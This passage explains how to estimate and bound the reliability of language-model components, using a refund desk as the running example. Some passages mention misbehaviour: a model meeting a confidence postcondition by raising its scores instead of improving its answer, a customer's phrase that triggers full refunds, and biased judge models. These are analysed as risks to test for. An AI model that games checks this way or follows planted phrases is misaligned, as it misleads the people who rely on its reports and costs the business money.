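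It separates hard conditions, which the agent must never break, from soft conditions, which it may break for a short time. At the refund desk, the approval rule and the refund limit would be hard. The soft conditions might be five requirements on the agent's messages, such as using the customer's language and mentioning the order number. If the preconditions hold when the session starts, (p, δ, k)-satisfaction requires that:

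- with probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard condition at any step of the session
- with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft conditions that it meets falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps

With δ = 0.2 and k = 2, the agent may miss one of the five soft conditions at any time. If it misses two, it has two steps to get back to four out of five.

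The probability p is a strict requirement because it applies to whole sessions. An agent that respects the hard conditions with probability 0.999 at each step, independently, gets through 100 steps without a violation only 90% of the time. The soft requirement allows an agent to spend most of a session below the threshold. An agent could repeatedly spend two steps below the threshold and one above it, and still satisfy the contract as long as the session ended on a step above the threshold.

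Some hard conditions, such as the refund limit and the approval rule, need no probability because ordinary code can enforce them on every run. A contract that accepted p = 0.99 for them would allow violations that code can prevent. The probability is useful for conditions that software can check but can't enforce, such as writing in the right language.

Other papers have since given the same three symbols different meanings. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing agents, ties p to a measured pass rate. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, treat δ as a matter of statistical confidence:

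| Source | p | δ | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Minimum probability that a session complies | Tolerated shortfall in soft conditions | Steps allowed for recovery |
| *AgentAssay* | Pass rate that the observations must exceed | Limit on a score for drift in behaviour | Number of consecutive observations |
| Bensalem and colleagues | Minimum probability that the contract holds | One minus the confidence level | Length of a window, in steps |

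A vendor's claim that its agent satisfies a contract with (0.95, 0.1, 3) therefore means little unless the vendor says which definition it used. The definition in *AgentAssay* also doesn't clearly separate a probability from the measurements used as evidence for it.

### Assumptions and guarantees with probabilities

Bensalem and colleagues also attach probabilities to assume-guarantee contracts. The original contract requires every trace of a component to lie in the guarantee G or outside the assumption A. In the probabilistic version, the probability should refer only to traces that satisfy A. Requiring a trace to lie in G or outside A with probability at least p would be too weak. If only 1% of traces satisfy A, a component that violates G on all of those traces would still meet the contract with p = 0.99.

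Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. A language model writes the plan, and three layers of software check it:

- The first layer compares the plan with the instructions and the home's rules. It would reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
- The second looks at the current surroundings. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
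- The third supervises the robot's movements as they happen.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F are the events that the first, second and third guarantees hold, then

P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

where P(O | U) is the probability of O on runs where U holds. With 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three factors, the whole system keeps its guarantees with probability 0.94. This equation is true of any three events and doesn't require them to be independent. However, somebody has to measure the second and third factors on runs where the earlier guarantees held. The rule in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* multiplies the components' separate probabilities instead, which does require an independence assumption, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two agents running on the same model often fail together.

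Bensalem and colleagues argue for their design without reporting measured values for the factors. They list as open problems how to estimate the bounds from runs that aren't independent and how to keep those bounds valid when conditions change after deployment.

### The 4/δ bound

In a loop of a language model and a sound verifier, a wrong proof costs only time and money. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, calculate how many attempts such a loop needs. They divide the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and getting the solver to accept the result. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the loop repeats the stage. (This δ has nothing to do with the one in the contracts.)

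If e is the average number of attempts at one stage, then e = 1 + (1 − δ)e, because the loop always makes one attempt and starts again with probability 1 − δ. So e = 1/δ, and the four stages together take 4/δ attempts on average. For δ = 0.5 that is eight attempts, and for δ = 0.3 about 13.

The average is correct under these assumptions, but the paper's formula for unusually long runs is not. Under that formula, the probability of needing more than n attempts is at most a constant times (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 0.5, the paper's definition makes the constant at most 8, so the probability of needing more than 13 attempts should be at most 8 × 0.5¹³, or about 0.1%. But the loop needs more than 13 attempts whenever the first 13 include three or fewer successes, which has a probability of 378/8,192, or about 4.6%. An engineer who used the formula to set a time limit would see far more runs cut off than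 expected.

Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials confirmed the average. For each of nine values of δ, a program drew random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up. The trials used no language model or verifier, so the agreement shows that the program works but is no evidence that real models behave this way.

The paper lists published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88 to show which values of δ are realistic. For example, the proof generator Baldur proved 47.9% of a set of theorems with one attempt at each. This average over theorems could mean that every theorem has a 47.9% chance of being proved on each attempt, or that Baldur always proves 47.9% of the theorems and never the rest. In the second case, the loop would run forever on more than half of the theorems.

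Experimental results suggest that the two differ on hard problems. In the LiveFMBench experiment with C programs, DeepSeek-R1 made 32 attempts at each of the newer programs and had no honest proof for 52.5% of them. If every attempt had succeeded independently with probability 0.36, the lowest rate in the list, fewer than one program in a million would have remained unproved.

The bound of 4/δ still holds if every attempt at every stage succeeds with probability at least δ, whatever happened before. For a false theorem, the minimum success probability is zero, and for other theorems it can't be determined from an average. Dantas and colleagues propose to monitor the success rate and to reset the model's context or adjust its temperature when the rate drops. This may help with a model whose performance changes over time, but the average can be good even when there is a problem the model will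 never solve.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is a theorem, as reliable as Hoare's division proof, but it magnifies any error in p. If the shop believes that p is 0.9 and the true value is 0.8, single calls fail twice as often as expected. The chance that three independent attempts all fail is eight times as high as expected, 8 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and for five attempts it is 32 times as high.

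## Estimating a failure rate from samples

To estimate the success rate in the retry formula, the shop has to run the language model on a sample of emails, have an employee mark each refund right or wrong, and work out which rates are compatible with the results. It can't calculate the rate from the model's weights. Failures are easier to count than successes, so p now stands for the probability of failure.

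### Counting failures

Suppose the model gets n refunds right in a row. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty surprise, set this chance to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% at that confidence level therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

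The 95% refers to the test procedure, not to the probability that this model meets the bound: if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this length would show no failures. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a single wrong refund in 3,000 gives an upper bound of 0.16%.

A model that fails now and then calls for an estimate with a margin of error. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the observed share of failures p̂ satisfies

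P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln 40 / (2ε²):

| Margin | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 738 |
| ±0.01 | 18,445 |
| ±0.001 | 1,844,440 |

Hoeffding's bound holds for every p, so it requires more trials than necessary when the model is good. If about 5% of refunds are wrong, the usual normal approximation needs only about 1,800 trials for ±0.01, but that number depends on the failure rate the shop is trying to estimate.

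Both formulas need independent trials. Running 300 emails ten times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials if the model fails on the same emails every time.

### Stopping when the results look good

The formulas also assume that the shop fixed n before it started. According to *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a paper on testing whether models can read price charts, people who pay for each query often stop when the budget runs out or because of interim results instead.

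If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a model has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A team that restarts the test after each failure, for up to ten attempts, has a 40% chance of completing one without a failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With unlimited attempts, the team is certain to succeed eventually, even if its model is much worse. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stopping when it looks favourable is a less obvious version of the same mistake. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) classes it as a form of "p-hacking".

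The shop can fix this by treating the test as a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 0.1% or more, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 0.1%. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no money on average, and the balance has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching $20. This bound comes from Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) also relies on. The shop can therefore check the balance after every email, stop whenever it likes, and reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence if the balance has reached $20.

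Betting all the money on each refund being right multiplies it by 1/0.999 per right refund and reaches $20 after 2,995 trials without a failure, so the rule of three is a bet of this kind. The first failure loses all the money, and a team that starts again is betting a new dollar. A more cautious bet multiplies the money by about 1.0005 for a right refund and by 0.5 for a wrong one. It needs 5,987 trials without a failure to reach $20, but some money remains after a failure, and each failure adds about 1,400 to the number of right refunds needed. Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945 works this way.

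To get an estimate, one can bet against every possible failure rate at once and keep the rates against which the balance has stayed below $20. This produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive a formula for such intervals by a related method. For right-or-wrong results after t trials it becomes

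p̂ ± 0.85 × √((ln ln 2t + 0.72 ln(10.4/0.05)) / t)

After 18,445 trials the margin is ±0.016, compared with Hoeffding's ±0.01, and it takes about 45,000 trials to reach ±0.01. Howard and colleagues also give tighter versions that need a computer to evaluate. The best of these stays within twice the width of an ordinary fixed-sample interval, which seems reasonable given that it lets the tester check the results while sampling continues.

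In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tried to reduce the number of trials by using earlier models' results to choose the most informative next question. On some of their synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate rules.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing by testing that a system meets the requirement takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

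Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before its first failure. Butler and Finelli then considered whether extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs would help. For six experimental programs, finding only the last bug that had to be removed to meet such a requirement would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

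Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, for an observer with no prior opinion of the system, t₀ hours without failure give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that it will survive another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, this observer can therefore give the system only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. A tester who has 1,000 hours for testing and wants a 50% chance of the system surviving a million must believe in roughly that chance before testing starts.

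For ordinary software, such a belief can have some basis. The best basis is a proof, because a proved program may have no faults. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes good development practice and proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the failure rate is exactly zero. A language model that samples from its full distribution cannot have a failure rate of exactly zero, and even with greedy decoding there is no specification of the right refund to prove the model against.

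Engineers can also calculate a system's reliability from its structure if they know how often each part fails and how the failures combine. Redundant parts, for example, help much less when they fail together. The refund code has parts with separate jobs, such as `min`. Nobody has specified a separate job for each of a neural network's billions of weights, so the weights have no individual failure rates to combine.

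Past experience is the remaining source of evidence. If n earlier products of the same process all met the requirement, and we had no prior opinion of the process, the probability that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eleven successes give 92%, far below what an aircraft requires. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody can measure how similar two programs are. A learned model has a record of past successes and failures, often a very long one, but it comes from other people's tasks. Retraining can also change every weight at once, whereas a programmer can replace one routine and leave the others unchanged.

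Testing is still useful for showing modest levels of reliability. According to the 2011 article, readers had wrongly credited the original paper with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible, so the weak point may now be the person or program that checks the results. If the shop's employee overlooks half of the wrong refunds, n trials with no reported failures support only an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate.

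Designers can also avoid needing an ultra-reliable component. British nuclear guidelines of the time prohibited assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so plants had to have separate safety mechanisms. The shop does this on a small scale when it caps the model's reply with `min`.

### Test emails and real emails

Every bound so far assumes that the test emails come from the same source as the emails the model will receive in use. A model's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

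Suppose the model gets 1% of English emails wrong and 10% of Portuguese ones. If 5% of emails are in Portuguese, the overall failure rate is 1.45%, and a large enough test will give roughly that figure. Then the shop starts advertising in Brazil, and half of its emails are now in Portuguese. The failure rate rises to 5.5% although the model hasn't changed, and the old estimate is correct only for last year's emails. If the shop has recorded the failure rate for each language, it can recalculate the average for the new mix, unless the mix includes a kind of email that the test didn't cover.

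Failure rates are harder to estimate when a customer chooses the input. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the model refund the whole order. A test of 3,000 random emails has a 74% chance of containing none of them, and an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate would be correct. But a customer who discovers the phrase can get a full refund every time, and may post it on a forum. Testing more random emails doesn't solve this, because the customer isn't choosing emails at random.

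Public benchmarks have their own selection of inputs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The second figure matters more to a shop that wants to hand over a whole type of task, because the first doesn't show whether the model is reliable on any particular task.

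Neither figure estimates how often these models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a person. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a desk that handles only text might do better.

### Randomised smoothing

A shop cannot control which emails arrive, but it can add randomness whose distribution it knows exactly. Randomised smoothing uses this added randomness to get a guarantee that holds, within limits, even for deliberately chosen inputs.

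Take a network f that sorts images into categories. The software adds random noise to every number in the image x, drawing it from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and runs f on many noisy copies. The smoothed classifier g returns the category that f is most likely to give for such a copy. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if f returns category A with probability at least q, where q is above one half, then g returns A for every image within a distance

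R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability q. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the images that f puts in A from the rest. Moving x a distance r towards that boundary lowers the probability of A from q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(q).

The shop estimates q, the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy, from samples. If f returns A for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the rule of three gives q ≥ 0.997 with 95% confidence, so R is about 2.75σ. If that bound on q is correct, no change to the image smaller than R can alter g's answer, even if an attacker chooses the change. The 5% risk that the bound is wrong comes only from the random noise the shop adds to make the copies.

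The guarantee covers g, not the original f. Like the robustness proofs for networks, it doesn't show that the answer is right. More noise makes the region larger but the images harder to recognise. Each certified answer here takes 1,000 runs of the network.

Small amounts of noise can't be added to words, so a version for text leaves words out instead. Suppose each copy of a 100-word email keeps ten words at random, and the model puts at least 95% of such copies in the category "damaged goods". If somebody replaces five words in the email, 42% of the copies will contain at least one replacement. Even if all of these changed category, at least 53% would still be in "damaged goods", so the majority would stay the same. With six replacements it might not. This method could protect the sorting of emails into broad categories, but it doesn't help with the amount, because ten random words seldom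 include it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set misses the correct one.

The shop needs n calibration emails for which staff have decided the right refund, and a score s(x, y) that measures how badly refund y fits the model's output for email x. A simple score is the difference in dollars between y and the model's amount. For an error rate α, the method is:

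- compute the score of the right refund for each of the n emails
- let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up
- for a new email x, return every refund y with s(x, y) ≤ q

With 99 calibration emails and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If that is $6 and the model proposes $20, the set runs from $14 to $26. The promise is

P(the right refund is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

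If the new email comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds for any model, but a bad model produces sets too large to be useful.

The probability averages over both the choice of calibration emails and the new emails. The true coverage varies around 90% from one set of 99 calibration emails to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

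A language model can write far too many replies to score them all, so researchers have adapted the method in two ways. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) samples several answers and keeps those that a verifier scores well enough. It aims to keep at least one correct answer, which is impossible if the model never produced one. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) splits a long answer into separate claims and deletes those whose uncertainty is above a threshold. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is correct. An answer with no claims left also meets this guarantee. GPT-4o labelled which claims were correct, so any falsehood it accepted counts as true.

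The coverage is also an average over prompts. If 80% of emails are easy and their sets contain the right refund 98% of the time, overall coverage reaches 90% even if the sets for the other 20% contain it only 58% of the time. Rubashevskii and colleagues found such an imbalance in Mistral 7B's answers about inventions and landmarks. A single threshold met the overall target but was too strict for inventions and too lax for landmarks.

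Ye and colleagues note that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each prompt without further assumptions. Both teams therefore let the threshold depend on features of the prompt. Rubashevskii and colleagues brought coverage in the two categories much closer to the target, though their formal guarantee is still only for the overall average. Ye and colleagues also guarantee coverage for groups that the chosen features describe. If one of those features is the email's language, coverage holds for English and Portuguese separately, but it may still fail for a group that the features don't describe.

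*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies conformal control while a model is reasoning, and the method's measured coverage met the target at every level tested. This result is a useful check on the software, but the theorem predicts it whenever the test and calibration questions come from the same source, so it is little evidence of how well the method works on questions from a different source.

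A shop might pay automatically when a sampled set contains a single amount and send all other emails to staff. The 90% then applies to all emails together, not to the automatically paid ones alone. If half of the sets contain a single amount and all the misses fall among them, one automatic refund in five is wrong even though the conformal guarantee still holds.

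## Checking and retrying a model's outputs

If a model gets 10% of refunds wrong, the shop can still pay fewer than 10% of customers the wrong amount by checking each reply before sending the money. Software can prevent malformed replies as the model generates them. It can also test a finished reply and request another if it fails, or have a second language model evaluate it.

### Ruling out tokens during generation

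The refund code expects a number, but a language model may write "Sure, $20 seems fair!" Constrained decoding prevents this. The shop supplies a schema, which lists the fields of a valid reply and their types. Here the schema has one field, `amount`, which must be a number, and the reply must be in JSON, a common text format for data. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes what happens next:

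- The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the valid replies.
- Before each token, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply. An opening brace is fine at the start, but not after `{"am`.
- It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and A is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token gets the new probability

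q(t) = p(t) / Σₐ p(a), with the sum over all a in A

Masking discards tokens that would break a grammar's rules, unlike top-k and top-p, which discard unlikely tokens. This restricts R, the set of possible traces, to replies that fit the grammar, without requiring analysis of the network's weights. In OpenAI's tests, a model followed complicated schemas 93% of the time with training alone, and masking raised this to 100%.

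The guarantee covers only the form of a reply, and even that has exceptions. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking doesn't ensure that a reply ends or that its content is correct. A reply that reaches the length limit may stop in the middle of a field, and a refusal doesn't follow the schema at all. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* warns that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation. STORM, the program that treated "no" as approval because its code looked for "No", would therefore still need a comparison that ignores case.

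Anthropic's schemas can't set a minimum or maximum for a number, so the refund limit has to stay in ordinary code. Other tools do allow ranges, but a range can hide an error. Suppose the model writes one digit at a time and is about to propose $200 on a $60 order. A grammar for numbers up to 60 permits the 2 and the first 0 but not the second, so the reply becomes $20. The reply looks normal, and nobody finds out that the model misread the order. Meyer objected for the same reason to routines that silently correct bad values.

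### How masking changes the probabilities

Masking removes invalid replies, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the valid ones. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with strings of five binary digits. The grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. A model that picks each digit at random is equally likely to produce any of these 17, so each should have probability 1/17 among valid strings. With masking, 00000 has probability 1/2, because half of all runs start with 0 and the mask then forces the other four digits to be 0.

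The same effect could turn an approval into a refusal. Suppose the shop asks whether a customer should get a refund, and the grammar permits only "Yes" and "No":

| Reply | Free | Invalid replies discarded | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.35 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| No problem, we'll refund you | 0.60 | – | – |

In 65% of runs the model starts with "No", and the mask then blocks " problem". *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that to avoid this, the decoder would have to weight each token by the probability that the model would go on to complete a valid reply. Computing that probability exactly is intractable. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from 1,000 sample replies per grammar. On average this brings the distribution four to five times closer to the right one, by a standard measure, and takes at most 25% longer than masking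 alone.

The shop could also let the model write freely and discard replies until one is valid. This gives exactly the proportions in the middle column, but takes 2.5 attempts on average here and far more when valid replies are rare.

### Does masking make answers worse?

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it doesn't, under certain conditions. At each token of the right answer, masking divides the model's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1. If Z is the product of these totals, then

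P(right answer, masked) = P(right answer, free) / Z ≥ P(right answer, free)

The prompt and any reasoning before the answer must be the same in both cases, and the grammar must permit the right answer.

The table is consistent with the theorem. If "Yes" is right, its probability is 0.35 with or without the mask. But "No problem, we'll refund you" counts as wrong in the theorem because of its format. An employee would have understood that reply, and a program would at least have detected the wrong format. With the mask, the same run produces a well-formed "No", which nobody has any reason to question.

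In tests on eleven open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that masking matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and format were the same. Constraints on content gave the most consistent gains. In one task, Llama3-8B reasoned freely and then had to join the last letters of four names. Requiring exactly four letters raised its accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing the format alone made no difference. But when the whole reply, including the reasoning, had to be in JSON, enforcing the format alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 23.1% to 86.7%.

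Earlier studies had attributed sizeable losses of accuracy to masking. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of the mask. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and reformat the answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Three newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, did very badly on mathematics problems when a mask forced it to write XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

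Studies disagree on whether even the prompt has an effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis in which the format made no difference in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The worst results come from very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than two billion parameters on simple puzzles. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, one of these models turned requests for meetings into calendar entries. All its entries were valid even without enforcement, but enforcing the schema lowered the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48%. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

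Nguyen and colleagues' theorem rules out such a fall if its conditions hold, so something besides the mask probably differed. For instance, the schema may have excluded the spacing or field order the model usually used in correct entries. A shop that only counted valid replies would not have noticed the fall. Ray advises letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint at the end, which Lee and colleagues' results also support.

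### Retrying with an error message

Masking works for rules that a grammar can express. For other rules, software can test the finished reply and ask the model to try again if the test fails. DSPy Assertions, released in 2023, was an early version of this for DSPy, a Python library for building programs out of model calls. When a condition failed, the library repeated the call with the failed reply and an error message added to the prompt. If the retries ran out, a condition marked `Assert` stopped the program, while one marked `Suggest` logged the failure and let the program continue. Later versions of DSPy replaced these assertions with other retry modules.

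Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, builds the same idea into a contract in Meyer's sense. For each model call, the software takes these steps:

1. Check that the input has the declared types.
2. Evaluate the precondition. If it fails, the software may ask the model to repair the input.
3. Ask the model for an output of the declared type.
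4. Evaluate the postcondition.
5. If it fails, add the error message to those from earlier attempts and ask for a corrected output, up to a set number of times.
6. Run the component's own final method, whether or not the contract was met.

When a model handles refunds, a postcondition might fail with the message "The refund of $200 exceeds the order total of $60." Adding this message to the model's input shows what to change, so the next attempt doesn't start from the same state. Eiffel's `retry` needs a similar change of state when a routine is deterministic, because the routine would otherwise fail in the same way again.

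The layer departs from Eiffel in two ways. A failed precondition in Eiffel is a bug in the caller, but here the model may rewrite the input until it passes, which could mean inventing a total for an order that has none. In the final step, a routine can also fail its contract and still return normally with the model's unchecked output, which Meyer did not allow. The author's blog post *Taming Uncertainty* recommends returning an empty or default value instead and leaves the programmer to check whether the contract succeeded. For a refund, the obvious default is zero, which meets the contract but leaves the customer with nothing. Passing the email to an employee would be a better fallback.

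Error messages can also lead the model to satisfy the check without improving the answer. In the blog post's example, a model extracts facts from a legal document and gives each a confidence score. If a score is too low, the error message gives the threshold and includes a request for meaningful and relevant relationships. The model can then satisfy the postcondition either by finding better facts or by reporting the same facts with higher scores.

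Leoveanu-Condrei proposes measuring the share of runs in which all conditions pass, but reports no measurements. The share of correct outputs could be much lower, since an output can pass the checks and still be wrong.

### When checking is easier than producing

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Sorting 10,000 numbers takes roughly 130,000 comparisons. To check the result, a program compares each number with the next, which takes 9,999 comparisons, and then confirms that every number occurs as often as in the input. Proofs are also easier to check than to produce, and so is code with a thorough test suite, which may run in seconds.

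In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) classify proof checkers as oracles, which never accept a wrong answer, and treat unit tests and judge models as imperfect. Lean's kernel has had errors, so even proof checkers only approximate an oracle. In one of the paper's exercises, a model had to write a program that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its program also converted fractions to whole numbers, which is wrong, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

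Checking a summary can be as hard as writing one. For each statement, the checker has to find and understand the relevant part of the email. To notice omissions, the checker also has to read the whole email and decide what the summary should contain, just as the writer had to. Likewise, a checker can't confirm that $20 is the right refund without working out the right refund. In these cases the check is a second attempt at the task, so its reliability depends on how well the checker can do the task.

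### How reliable are judge models?

Shops can't pay an employee to make that second attempt for every email, so they often use a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's output is acceptable. Judges are stochastic too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked judges which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts changed when the same question was repeated, and for 28% of the questions the rate was above 20%. A majority vote needed about 11 trials on average to have a 95% probability of matching the judge's verdict over 50 trials.

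A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong, for example because it always prefers the first answer it reads. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that high consistency often hides a severe bias towards answers in a particular position. It also found that a judge's rank among the 21 could differ by as many as 14 places between benchmarks, so a good score on a public test is weak evidence that a judge will do well on refunds.

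Judges also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that a specialised decision model had got wrong with high confidence. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with an expected figure of about 121. The study considers the possibility that some of these "errors" are labelling mistakes, in which the written criterion clearly pointed to one answer and the person who labelled the case chose another.

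The best-known bias is a judge's preference for its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding which model wrote the answer made little difference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work that found a similar preference for models from the judge's own family and for models that behave like the judge.

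*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments on whether LLM judges favour their own answers, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Most of the apparent favouritism remained, although the judge no longer had an answer of its own to favour. On average, the judge's uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias.

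The medical result doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because a judge that misreads a question will probably approve an answer based on the same misreading, whoever wrote it. The reason hardly matters for the shop, because a model that both proposes and judges refunds may well misread an email the same way both times.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

Suppose the model gets 90% of refunds right, and the check passes every right refund and 20% of the wrong ones. The second figure is the check's false acceptance rate. Out of 1,000 replies:

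| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right refunds | 900 | 0 |
| 100 wrong refunds | 20 | 80 |

The check accepts 920 replies, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 2.2%. If the shop retries the 80 rejected cases and the new attempts are independent, the newly accepted replies will also contain about 90 right ones for every two wrong ones. The error rate among accepted refunds therefore stays at 2.2% however often the shop retries. Three attempts would give the right refund 97.8% of the time with this check, compared with 99.9% with a perfect one.

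For a model with accuracy a and a check with false acceptance rate f, the share of accepted replies that are wrong is

(1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so the shop needs a better model or a better check to lower the result. Halving f to 10%, for example, lowers the result to 1.1%.

More of the accepted refunds are wrong if the check and the model fail on the same emails. Suppose the check still catches 80% of wrong refunds in general but only 40% of the ones this model produces, because it misreads emails in the same way as the model. Then f is 60%, and 6.3% of accepted refunds are wrong.

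Retrying makes matters worse if the model always handles nine emails in ten correctly and always misreads the tenth. The table shows the share of accepted refunds that are wrong, assuming that the check judges each new reply afresh:

| Model's errors | f | One attempt | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Random | 60% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Always the same emails | 20% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
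| Always the same emails | 60% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 10.0% |

In the last two rows, the model gets every easy email right on the first attempt, so the shop retries only the emails that the model misreads, and every refund accepted on a retry is wrong. The shop would do better to try once and send the rejected cases to staff.

Real tasks seem to lie between these extremes. Stroebl and colleagues had models write at least 200 programs for each exercise in HumanEval, accepted those that passed the standard tests, and then checked these with a much larger set of tests. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy exercises quickly and the retries went to the hard ones. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared,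 even if computing is free. Weaker models also had more wrong programs among those that passed, and some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many times they retried.

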